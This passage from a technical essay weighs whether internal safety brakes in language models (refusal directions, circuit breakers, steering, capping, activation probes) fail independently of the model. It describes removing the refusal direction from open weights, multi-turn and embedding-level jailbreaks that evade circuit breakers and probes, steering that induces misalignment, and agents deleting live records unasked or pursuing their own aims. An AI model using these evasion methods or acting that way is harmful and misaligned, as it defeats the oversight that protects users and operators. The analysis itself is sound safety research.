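Now suppose the hard tenth of inputs for method A in the example is a different tenth from the hard inputs for method B. Each program still fails 10 percent of the time, but they fail together on only 0.19 percent of inputs, about a fifth of the rate under independence. Two layers can therefore do better than independence. Littlewood thinks a negative covariance is unlikely in practice, though, and an analyst would need evidence about which inputs are hard for each method before claiming one.

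### The Knight–Leveson experiment

In the best-known test of independence, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), 27 students each wrote a version of the same program in Pascal from one specification. Nine were at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, and all were told not to discuss the project with each other. The program reads simulated radar data and determines whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every version.

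Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs was wrong. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of inputs.

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of them. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it.

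Programs written at different universities also failed on the same inputs, so a shared university did not explain the overlap. One Irvine program failed on 936 inputs, and one Virginia program also failed on 325 of those, a conditional miss rate of 35 percent. Across all inputs, the Virginia program failed 0.2 percent of the time. Testing it alone would therefore have underestimated its conditional miss rate by a factor of about 150.

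About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but not at the limited precision of the task. Others overlooked one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory, and that shared faults may also be more likely to survive testing. They did not blame the specification, which earlier use had already cleared of ambiguities.

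The result annoyed supporters of N-version programming, above all Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped propose the technique, and several of his former students. In *Software Fault Tolerance*, Avizienis (1990) describes a disciplined process, with rules that isolate the teams and explicit requirements for diversity. The critics argued that Knight and Leveson had instead measured a casual classroom exercise with too little testing. In a UCLA study of six programs, the critics had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

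In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults misses the point, because two different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They found no test of independence in the critics' published work. They also pointed out that their students' programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. A later NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities tested for independence and also rejected it. One of the critics, John Kelly, was in the group that did the analysis. On the narrow question of independence, Knight and Leveson clearly had the stronger case.

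Their own figures show that diversity helps, and they never concluded otherwise. A single program failed on average 7 times in 10,000, and a majority vote of three failed 0.4 times in 10,000, about seventeen times less often. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that the vote would have failed about once in a million, several hundred times less often than a single program. Manufacturers have disagreed about whether such gains outweigh the drawbacks. Airbus used diverse software in the flight controls of its A320, A330 and A340 families. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have limited the conversations between software and system engineers that help to catch mistakes in the requirements.

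In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. In 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to draw the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

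Ron and colleagues emphasise that voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But most of that gain probably came from outvoting one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged about 173 failures. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because a vote cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

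More testing does not remove the difficulty for systems that must be extremely reliable. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at that level of reliability, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace experiments.

### Pairing a complex channel with a simple one

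In one arrangement, an analyst can multiply probabilities without knowing which inputs are hard. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) develops the idea from the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut the reactor down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to argue that they contain no faults, and it was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less, and is simple enough that an engineer might plausibly claim it has no design faults.

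Littlewood and Rushby therefore ask different questions about the two channels. For the complex one, they ask how often it fails. For the simple one, they ask how likely it is to be imperfect, meaning that it contains some fault that would make it fail on at least one demand, however rare. They then prove that:

*P(both fail) ≤ P(complex channel fails) × P(simple channel is imperfect)*

If the simple channel is perfect, the system never fails. If it is imperfect, in the worst case it fails every time the complex channel does. The system can therefore fail only when the complex channel fails and the simple channel is imperfect. If the complex channel has a failure rate of 0.001 per demand and the simple channel has a 1 percent chance of being imperfect, the chance that the system fails on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000.

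The multiplication is valid because whether a channel is imperfect, meaning that it contains a fault, doesn't depend on the demand. When one complex channel fails, the demand was probably a hard one, so a second complex channel is more likely to fail too. But a hard demand doesn't change the probability that a channel is imperfect, so there is no covariance to estimate.

The argument needs strong evidence about the simple channel, such as a formal proof that the software meets its specification, and testing in which it never fails, because a single failure disproves the claim that the channel is perfect. The two channels must also share almost no machinery, and the safety requirements for both must be correct. If engineers misunderstand what counts as dangerous, both channels may work as designed and still let the accident happen.

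Such doubts also connect an assessor's beliefs about the two channels. If the complex channel fails in testing, the assessor might wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, and so trust the simple channel less. To account for this, Littlewood and Rushby assign a probability *C* to something common to both channels being wrong, and assume that the system fails in that case. The total is then *C* + (1 − *C*) × the product, which has the same form as the formula for *s*. They suggest 0.00001 as a cautious value for *C*. In the example above, that would double the estimated risk, and no improvement to either channel could bring the estimate below *C*. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a simple channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

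Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, recommend a similar pairing for AI, with a highly assured guard that checks a system's behaviour while it runs, for tasks where checking a result is easier than producing it. They expect a second, differently built component would improve safety too, but say it is very hard to establish by how much. They also say that engineers can't yet understand in detail how machine-learning components work, and have to rely on testing them from the outside, which gives very low confidence. On that view, nobody could now credibly claim that a brake in a model's own weights is perfect.

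The database company's approval check is a better candidate for a claim of perfection. The rule that every deletion must wait for an employee's confirmation might take only a few lines of code, and an engineer could examine all of them. The claim would cover those lines but not the employee, who may be confused by the same requests that confuse the model.

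## How internal brakes work and what they share with the model

Engineers divide an automatic safety function into three parts: a sensor that takes a measurement, decision logic that compares it with a limit, and a final element that acts. In the fired heater, these are a temperature sensor, a safety controller and the fuel valve. The division lets an analyst see what a safeguard shares with the equipment it protects. The petrol tank's alarm shared its sensor with the level gauge, and the heater's shutdown shared its final element with the flame control.

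An internal brake needs the same three parts: a sensor, which is something in the activations that differs when the model is about to produce something harmful; logic that turns that difference into a decision; and a final element that changes the output. A probe's developers can build the logic and the final element themselves and take only the sensor from the model. Training produces all three parts of a trained-in brake at once, and researchers have to work out afterwards which components do what.

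### Refusal as a direction

In refusal training, developers fine-tune a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for replies that people judge to be safer. The weights change until the model is likely to refuse harmful requests, but nobody specifies how it should tell them from harmless ones.

Researchers look for the mechanism in the residual stream. For each token, the stream holds a list of numbers, and every layer of the model adds its results to that list. In Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 numbers, so it marks a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. The further the point lies along a direction, the more strongly it represents the concept.

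Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that a single direction largely controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. For each model, they averaged the activations on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. This gave a candidate direction at every layer for each of the tokens that follow the instruction, and they kept the candidate that worked best on a separate set of instructions.

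Suppose a model had only two activations per token, and they averaged (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0), so the refusal direction lies along the first axis. Removing the direction means setting the first number to zero, which turns (5, 2) into (0, 2). Adding the difference to a harmless request turns (1, 2) into (5, 2), the average for a harmful one.

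Normally, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. When Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer, refusals largely disappeared and the models gave unsafe answers. Adding it at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can permanently remove this direction with little effect on the model's other abilities. After this change, Qwen 7B complied with 79 percent of 159 harmful requests. Llama-2 7B complied with 80 percent without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation), but with only 23 percent with its default one. So in some models, refusal doesn't depend entirely on this direction.

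Later researchers found that refusal involves more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, recounts two findings from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues identified families of directions that can each control refusal. Jiachen Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from the direction for refusal, and showed that a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the activations still represent the request as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds different directions for eleven categories of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of tasks the model can't do. But pushing the activations along any of these directions had much the same effect, making the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often.

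### From detecting harm to refusing

If a model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, something has to connect them. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for this connection in three small open models, using harmful requests and questions that are politically sensitive in China.

Frank's companion study, *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), had already shown that models can learn to detect the same topic but learn different responses to it. In a sample of Chinese-language answers on sensitive subjects, Qwen2.5-7B produced propaganda 94 percent of the time, while GLM-4-9B answered accurately 88 percent of the time. Yet simple classifiers could identify the sensitive prompts from the activations of all four models in the study with at least 93.8 percent accuracy.

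In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank traced the next steps through attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 heads, a signal that separates sensitive prompts from ordinary ones forms at layers 15 and 16. A head at layer 17, which Frank calls the gate, then starts a process that leads towards refusal, and heads in later layers amplify it. Disabling the gate weakened the contributions of five of the six later heads Frank tested. The other two models, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, have the same sequence at different layers, though disabling the gate weakened a smaller share of their later heads.

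The sequence resembles a sensor, decision logic and a final element, but the gate is not a simple switch. In Phi-4-mini, human readers counted 33 refusals out of 33 before any change, 32 after Frank disabled the gate, and 8 after Frank disabled ten heads across several layers. In Gemma-2-2B, disabling a group of heads barely changed the number of refusals. The evidence for the gate therefore comes mainly from internal measurements, while the behavioural evidence suggests that many components contribute to refusals.

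This spread gives refusal some redundancy, since it can survive the loss of any one head. But the heads are not independent, because the later ones respond partly to the same earlier signal, like several shutdown devices that take their readings from one pipe. An input that prevents the signal from forming, or a change to the weights that produce it, could disable many of these heads at once.

### How circuit breakers work

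Refusal training teaches a model to begin a refusal but does not remove its ability to produce the harmful answer. An attacker who gets past the first few words can often obtain the rest. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method called representation rerouting, which targets that ability directly by disrupting the activations that would produce a harmful answer.

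Circuit breaker training needs two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful exchanges, which Zou and colleagues generated with a model that had no safety training. The retain set contains ordinary conversations that the model should still handle as before. A model that already refuses harmful requests is harder to train this way, because a harmful request may produce the activations of a refusal instead of those of a harmful answer. Zou and colleagues therefore deleted the requests from some examples and left only the harmful answers. They also added refusals to Llama-3's retain set so that the training would not damage the model's existing refusals.

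Training then uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen as a reference. The other has small sets of added weights, called adapters, and only these change. At each step, both copies process the same harmful and harmless text, and the training compares their activations at chosen layers. In the main experiments, these were layers 10 and 20 for both language models.

For the harmful text, the training tries to make the new activations point in a direction unrelated to the original ones:

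*rerouting loss = max(0, cosine similarity of the original and new activations)*

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the original activation is (3, 4), an unchanged copy has a similarity of 1. Moving it to (5, 0) reduces the similarity to 0.6, and moving it to (4, −3) reduces it to 0. At that point the loss is zero and training stops turning the activation further from the original, because the maximum in the formula keeps the loss from falling below zero.

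For the harmless text, the training tries to keep the activations where they were:

*retain loss = distance between the original and new activations*

The total loss is a weighted sum of the rerouting loss and the retain loss, and the weights change during training. At step *t* of *T*, the rerouting loss has weight α(1 − *t*/2*T*) and the retain loss has weight α*t*/2*T*. Zou and colleagues set α to 10 for Llama-3 and trained for 150 steps, which took 20 minutes on a single processor. The rerouting weight therefore fell from 10 to 5, while the retain weight rose from almost 0 to 5. Training first breaks up the harmful activations, then the emphasis shifts toward repairing any damage to ordinary ones.

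When the finished model's activations start to resemble those behind the harmful examples, the altered weights themselves, rather than a separate alarm, send the activations somewhere that doesn't support a coherent harmful answer. In one test, Zou and colleagues supplied the opening words of a drug recipe as though the model had already written them. The activations began to diverge sharply from the original model's at layer 10 while the model was still processing those words.

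### What circuit breakers achieved

Zou and colleagues tested two models on harmful requests from a standard benchmark, both without an attack and under nine kinds of attack that the training had not included:

| Measure | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered, no attack | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
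| Harmful requests answered, average of all ten conditions | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| Harmless requests refused | 2.0% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 6.2% |
| Conversation quality, out of 10 | 7.60 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |

For Llama-3, this is a tenfold reduction on top of ordinary refusal training, but the model also refused almost three times as many harmless requests. A version of Mistral that other researchers had trained against one particular attack still answered 31.7 percent of the harmful requests on average, and its conversation score fell to 6.00.

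A separate test is closer to the case of the database agent. Zou and colleagues gave Llama-3 100 requests to do harm by calling software functions, such as sending a fraudulent email. The original model complied with 58 percent of them, and with 82 percent when the testers forced its reply to begin with the name of a function. Circuit breakers reduced these rates to 8 and 14 percent without lowering the model's score on a test of ordinary function calls. A written instruction to avoid harm reduced them only to 29 and 78 percent. Each time, however, a user had asked for the harm.

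The protection also depends on which harms the training set covers. When Zou and colleagues trained on one category of harm and tested on others, robustness depended largely on how similar the test category was to the training category. Training on broad categories such as illegal activities generalized better than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime.

Zou and colleagues expected the method to work against any attack, because the activations behind a harmful output should not depend on how the attacker elicited it. Later evaluations contradict this. In a 2025 Microsoft study, *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues tested Llama-3 with attacks that begin with innocent questions and work up to the harmful one over several turns. An automated version succeeded in 54.2 percent of attempts against the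 model with circuit breakers, only slightly less often than against the original model. The scoring software sometimes counted a success that the researchers would not have, so the true rate may be lower.

Bullwinkel and colleagues then examined five successful conversations in detail. They measured the model's activations as it processed the final harmful answer, once after a direct request for the harmful material and once after the whole conversation. The activations tended to resemble those of harmful text after the direct request, but mostly resembled those of harmless text after the conversation, so the circuit breakers had little to act on.

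*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites an even worse result from Schwinn and Geisler, who modified one of the attacks in the original evaluation and defeated both released models every time. Their attack changes the numbers that represent the input inside the model, which a customer typing into a hosted service can't do. The result is therefore strong evidence that the models can still produce the harmful answers, but weak evidence about how often circuit breakers would fail in ordinary use. Zou and colleagues had limited their claims to single-turn conversations, where the tenfold reduction is still substantial.

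### Steering and capping

After an activation edit at one layer, the layers that follow continue the calculation from the altered numbers. The simplest edit is steering, which adds a steering vector *v*, a fixed list of numbers, to the activation *h*:

*new h = h + αv*

The strength α is a number the operator chooses. Adding the refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues did, is an example of steering. It makes a poor brake by itself because it affects every request in the same way, so an α large enough to stop harmful answers may stop harmless ones too.

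Capping acts only when an activation leaves its normal range. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed it in *The Assistant Axis* to stop models from slipping out of their usual character. They had three open models answer 240 questions, normally and while playing 275 characters such as a consultant, a ghost and a leviathan. They subtracted the average activation for the characters from the average for the normal assistant. The resulting direction, the assistant axis, measures how closely a model's behavior matches its usual helpful character.

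A model's position on the axis can change without any attack. In simulated conversations about coding and writing, the models stayed close to their normal position. They drifted away from it when the user was emotionally distressed or pressed them about their own consciousness. In one such conversation, Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging a simulated user's thoughts of suicide.

Capping sets a floor τ under the activation's position on the axis:

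*new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)*

Here *v* is the assistant axis, scaled to have length 1, and *h·v* is the activation's position along it. Suppose the floor is 4. If the position is 6, 6 − 4 is positive, so the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 1, 1 − 4 is −3, so the formula adds 3*v*, which raises the position to 4 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

Lu and colleagues set the floor at the 25th percentile of the recorded positions, roughly the normal assistant's average position. Capping a single layer had little useful effect. The best settings capped eight adjacent layers out of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and sixteen out of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, both in the later part of the model.

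With these settings, capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60 percent on 1,100 prompts that tell the model to adopt a harmful character. The models' overall scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall. When Lu and colleagues replayed the conversation with the distressed user, the capped model recognised the signs of distress and suggested contact with other people.

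A 60 percent cut is a risk reduction factor of 2.5, well below the factor of 10 that a standard protection layer provides. The 60 percent figure may be somewhat optimistic, because Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the floor by comparing many settings on these same measures. They tested no frontier models, and they describe using capping in real products as an open challenge.

More important for the database agent, the axis measures departure from the assistant character, which is only moderately correlated with harm. Lu and colleagues found that an angel and a demon lie about equally far from the assistant, though the demon gives more harmful answers. Coding conversations keep a model near its normal position, so an agent could delete live records while its position stayed above the floor, and capping would do nothing. An engineer would reject capping as a safeguard for that scenario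 because it lacks functionality, before considering its independence.

The floor also has to suit the inputs. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that floors set from English conversations do not transfer to other languages. If a model's normal position in some language lies below the English floor, capping will alter ordinary replies. In *Constitutional adapters* (2026), steering towards refusal did reasonably well against single-message attacks, but not against attacks that built up over several turns. Other edits in the same paper did considerably better against the multi-turn attacks.

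### When the brake causes the harm

Activation edits can also make a safe model harmful. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code. They ran the original and the copy on the same 6,000 prompts, averaged the differences between their activations, and used the result to steer the original. The steered model gave harmful answers in all 16 categories of two safety tests, including categories unrelated to code, whereas the original had given almost none. The rate of harmful answers rose with steering strength, then fell at high strengths as the output became incoherent.

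Cao and colleagues took their vector from a badly behaved model, which no one designing a brake would do. But they also describe earlier work in which the edits had no harmful purpose. Korznikov and colleagues (2025) found that even random vectors can weaken refusal. Xiong and colleagues (2026) steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests or to produce output in a fixed format, and jailbreaks then succeeded more often.

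A process engineer would therefore treat the edit as a possible initiating event as well as a protection layer. If a wrong vector or excessive strength causes harmful output and also weakens the model's refusals, the engineer can give the edit no credit as protection in that scenario, and may have to give refusal training less credit too.

### How a probe works

A probe changes nothing in the model. In its simplest form, the linear probe, it multiplies each activation by a weight of its own, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

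*score = σ(w·h + b)*

Here *h* is the list of activations for a token, *w* is the probe's list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. It turns −3 into 0.05, 0 into 0.5 and 3 into 0.95. Developers find *w* and *b* by training on exchanges that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-weight model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights.

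The basic linear probe that Kramár and colleagues use as a baseline gives a whole prompt a single score by averaging *w·h* over all the tokens. A probe that has to stop an answer partway through needs a running score instead. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* calculates a total at every token and smooths it over recent ones, so that a single odd token doesn't trigger it. Suppose fifteen tokens have totals of −3 and the sixteenth has a total of 10. The last token alone would score above 0.99, but the average of the sixteen totals is about −2.2, which gives a score of 0.1.

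Training a probe to give a running score is harder than training it to give a single verdict, because each label covers a whole exchange. A harmful exchange often begins harmlessly, and a probe trained to score every token in it as harmful would raise false alarms on any conversation with a similar opening. The Anthropic researchers therefore gave the most weight in training to the tokens with the highest scores. The probe can then give the opening low scores without penalty, as long as it gives high scores once the harm appears. In their tests, this weighting and the smoothing each helped, and the two together worked best. The probe was also most accurate when it read every layer of the model.

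The brake decides whether to act by comparing a score with a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harm but also interrupts more innocent users. In Anthropic's system, the probe only refers exchanges to a second classifier, so it could flag about 5.5 percent of traffic without refusing all of it. The whole system refused only 0.05 percent.

A probe's high accuracy on its training examples is weak evidence that it detects what it is meant to detect. Activations contain so many numbers that some combination of them can often fit any set of labels, even meaningless ones. Frank's probes for political content reached 100 percent accuracy on their training examples, but so did control probes that Frank had trained on randomly shuffled labels. The two differed only when Frank tested them on a political category left out of the training. The real probes then scored between 91 and 100 percent,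 while the controls fell to chance.

### From alarm to action

Khatri's library, Undercurrent, can run a probe in two ways. An inline probe makes the model wait for its result and can abort the request. An asynchronous probe runs alongside the model and only reports what it finds. If it falls behind, the library by default discards the oldest unprocessed readings, so the model doesn't slow down but the probe misses part of the exchange.

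Even an inline probe may act slightly late. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, processes many requests together and checks for aborted ones only between steps. Khatri therefore expects the model to produce at least one more token after the one that triggers the probe, and a few under heavy load. An extra token hardly matters in a chemical recipe, but it could complete a command from the database agent, so the company would have to hold each command until the probe had scored all of it.

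The connection between the probe and the model can also fail. In some models, vLLM postpones one of the additions that make up the residual stream. Software that copies the most obvious set of numbers then gets only part of the stream, and a probe trained on the full stream produces scores that look normal but mean little. Undercurrent does the missing addition itself and stops with an error if it meets a format it doesn't recognise. Copying only part of the stream is like having a blockage in the narrow pipe between a pressure sensor and the process, and Bridges and Casarez count that pipe as part of the protection layer.

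The threshold, the timeout and the abort command are at least separate from the model, so an engineer can test them by feeding in artificial scores, without having to make the model misbehave. Engineers can't test the decision logic of a trained-in brake this way, because it has no separate input.

Zou and colleagues compared the two approaches by training probes on the same data as their circuit breakers and stopping the output whenever a probe flagged a token. They set the threshold so that the probes refused about as many harmless requests as the circuit breakers did. Averaged across five test conditions, Llama-3 answered 32.6 percent of harmful requests with refusal training alone, 9.0 percent with a linear probe, 6.8 percent with a slightly more complex probe, and 3.1 percent with circuit breakers. The probes came fairly close to the circuit breakers, but the comparison favours the probes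 because the attacks were not aimed at them. *Revisiting JBShield* describes work by Bailey and colleagues in which attackers with access to a model's internals systematically got past the best defences of this kind by finding harmful answers whose activations looked harmless.

### What a shared sensor means for a probe

Whether a probe adds protection to refusal training depends on which part of the model has failed. Suppose the database agent's activations represent a command as an unauthorised deletion of live records, but fine-tuning has damaged the link between that representation and refusal. The refusal training fails, but a probe that reads the representation can still flag the command. If the activations instead represent the live records as test data, both protections fail, because there is no representation of an unauthorised deletion to trigger either one.

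There is evidence of both kinds of failure. Jiachen Zhao and colleagues' jailbreaks suppressed refusals while the activations still represented the requests as harmful, so a probe could help. Bullwinkel and colleagues found the opposite in the multi-turn attacks. They trained probes that classified tokens from new single-turn examples with more than 99 percent accuracy, but by the end of the five successful conversations, the same probes classified most of the final harmful answer as harmless. The circuit breakers and the probes failed together because both depended on a representation that the conversation had shifted. Five conversations, chosen because the attack had worked, are far too few to estimate a conditional miss rate, but they do show that two brakes can fail for the same reason.

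For a probe, the shared-failure fraction *s* in the earlier formula includes only initiating events whose cause also distorts the activations the probe reads. For a trained-in brake, it also includes events whose cause damages the decision logic or the final element. If both brakes rely on the same representation, *s* should therefore be smaller for the probe, though a probe's design does not show how much smaller.

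An operator can also give up part of this advantage by steering the model instead of stopping its output. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, suggest that an alarm on a harmful request could prompt the system to steer the model towards a safe response. The final element would then lie partly inside the model again, and it could fail if the model no longer responded properly to steering. The table covers the case where the software only stops the output, and includes the database server's approval check for comparison.

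| Safeguard | Sensor | Decision logic | Final element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Inside: activations that represent harm | Inside: components that route the signal towards refusal | Inside: later layers that produce the refusal |
| Circuit breakers | Inside: activations like those behind the harmful training examples | Inside: altered weights, with no separate threshold | Inside: disrupted activations that spoil the answer |
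| Steering | None: the edit applies whatever the input | Outside: a fixed vector and strength | Shared: outside code makes the edit, and later layers turn it into output |
| Capping | Inside: the activation's position along a direction | Outside: a fixed floor | Shared: outside code makes the edit, and later layers turn it into output |
| Probe that stops the output | Inside: the activations the probe reads | Outside: the probe's weights and threshold | Outside: software that aborts the request |
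| Approval check on the database server | Outside: the command that reaches the server | Outside: a rule that every deletion needs confirmation, and an employee's judgement | Outside: the server, which holds the deletion |

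## Whether the hazard starts with the user or with the model

A safety engineer could reject every internal brake without testing any of them, by the following argument:

1. A safeguard earns credit only if the initiating event does not disable it.
2. The initiating event is the model going wrong.
3. An internal brake runs on the same model.
4. So an internal brake earns no credit.

If the argument is sound, a probe that catches 99 percent of harmful requests in tests deserves no more credit than an alarm that relies on a stuck gauge. But the model is the initiating event in only some hazard scenarios. Even in those, the fact that a brake running on the model shares parts with it does not show that the two fail together.

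### What the independence rule excludes

The argument starts from a rule that process safety engineers accept. Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), for example, applies it to the actions of human operators.

But a dependent safeguard may still reduce risk, and IEC 61511 allows limited credit even for an ordinary control system. Under the earlier formula, a brake provides no protection only if *s* is 1, meaning that whatever makes the model go wrong also disables the brake every time.

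### Misuse and model-initiated harm

In a model-initiated scenario, the model causes harm that nobody asked for. For example, an employee asks the database agent to clear out old test data, and the agent deletes live customer records, either by mistake or in pursuit of some aim of its own. The initiating event is a failure in the model's computation, so any brake that relies on the same computation is suspect.

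Suppose an employee asks the agent to break into a competitor's network. The request starts this misuse scenario, before the model has failed at anything. Refusal training is the first layer of protection, and a probe can be the second. The probe's value depends on its miss rate on the requests that get past the training.

The same harmful command can originate with the user or with the model. In an example from Alfano and colleagues, a user presents the destruction of a company's billing data as a routine clean-up and tells the agent to overwrite the ledger so that nobody can recover it. Their probe flagged the request, the model's reasoning and the command that followed. An agent might issue an identical command by mistake during an innocent task, but the conversation would then contain no harmful request for a probe to detect.

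Some hazards start with neither the user nor the model. For example, an outsider might hide instructions in a file that the agent reads during an innocent task. The outsider starts the harm, so the model is not the initiating event, but the user's request gives no warning of it.

In model-initiated scenarios, the analyst also has to check what the starting figure counts. Suppose the server's logs show one unauthorised deletion command a year. The model issued that command despite its refusal training, so the figure already excludes the deletions that the training prevented. An analyst who then multiplies the figure by 0.1 to account for the training counts the same protection twice. The multiplication is valid only if the starting figure counts the deletions the model would have attempted without the training.

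Layers of protection can fail together even when the initiating event comes from outside the model. *Cyber LOPA* (2020) argues that analysts of industrial plants can no longer assume that the control and safety systems fail independently once the possible causes include a cyberattack. Unlike a worn pump regulator, an attacker might also disable the shutdown. Jailbreaks raise the same problem, because wording that a user chooses to defeat the model's refusals may also change the activations that a probe reads, as happened in the five conversations that Bullwinkel and colleagues examined.

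### Shared parts and shared failures

If layers of protection share a part, that is a reason to look for failures that could affect more than one layer. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) discusses the protection systems of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, and advises engineers to look for such failures along each complete protection path, not just in single devices.

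For an internal brake, the equivalent task is to find out whether whatever stops the model from refusing also stops the brake. Often it may not. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks such as GCG, which automatically adds a string of tokens to a harmful request. These attacks suppress refusal signals at the end of the model's computation, but a pattern associated with refusal often persists at earlier points. The paper's detector, which reads activations from a selected range of layers, improved detection of several kinds of jailbreak in Qwen, Llama and Mistral models. Like the work by Jiachen Zhao and colleagues on separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, this suggests that a probe can keep working after the model's refusals have failed.

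*Constitutional Classifiers++* provides further evidence by comparing Anthropic's probe with classifiers outside the model. The paper measured how similarly different classifiers rank exchanges from least to most suspicious. The probe's ranking agreed less with an external classifier's ranking than two external classifiers' rankings agreed with each other. Combining the probe with an external classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two external classifiers, even though all three had learned from the same kind of data. But because the comparison was with other classifiers, it doesn't show how often the probe fails when the model's own refusals fail.

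Safeguards can also fail together without sharing any parts. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) compared gates that check an agent's proposed actions before they run. Two separate language models, acting as judges, each missed 10.5 percent of the 560 actions they should have blocked. If the judges had failed independently, both would have missed about 6 of the same actions. They both missed 29, about half of each judge's misses.

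Pairing a judge with a set of 174 fixed rules, which match patterns in the text of an action, worked much better. The rules missed 13.4 percent of the actions overall and about 12 percent of those that one of the judges missed, which is close to what would be expected if the rules and the judge failed independently. Nobody was trying to evade the gates, so these figures may not hold under attack. Yang also could not tell how much of the overlap in the judges' misses came from actions that would be hard for any judge, with estimates ranging from 32 to 62 percent.

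Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, looked more directly at safeguards around a single model. They gave Vicuna-7B, a small open model, seven safeguards, including two probes at different layers, a separate guard model that classifies prompts and answers, and a filter for unlikely text. An automated search then tried to get each of 100 harmful requests past each safeguard separately. For most pairs of safeguards, the search succeeded on much the same requests. Among the fifteen pairs that did not include the guard model, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, where 0 means no association and 1 means identical results.

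The control experiment gave a result similar to this apparent shared failure, even though the model had no safeguards. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the search repeatedly against that model, the results of pairs of runs had an average correlation of 0.62. Some harmful answers are easier to get from the model than others, whatever safeguards surround it. As in Eckhardt and Lee's theory, such differences in difficulty can make safeguards fail together. These differences accounted for 71 percent of the association between the safeguards on Vicuna, but only 34 percent on Llama-2, which refuses more readily.

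Alotaibi and Ahmed had expected the shared model to explain the overlap, but they conclude that their results neither establish nor refute this. Testing it would require changing the model while keeping the safeguards the same. Their test was also less informative than it might have been. Five of the seven safeguards barely reduced the success of the attacks, so their failures were essentially the model's failures.

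An analyst deciding on credit for two safeguards does not need to know whether they miss the same requests because both depend on the same activations or because some requests are hard for any safeguard. The conditional miss rate includes the effect in either case.

### Who has to prove independence

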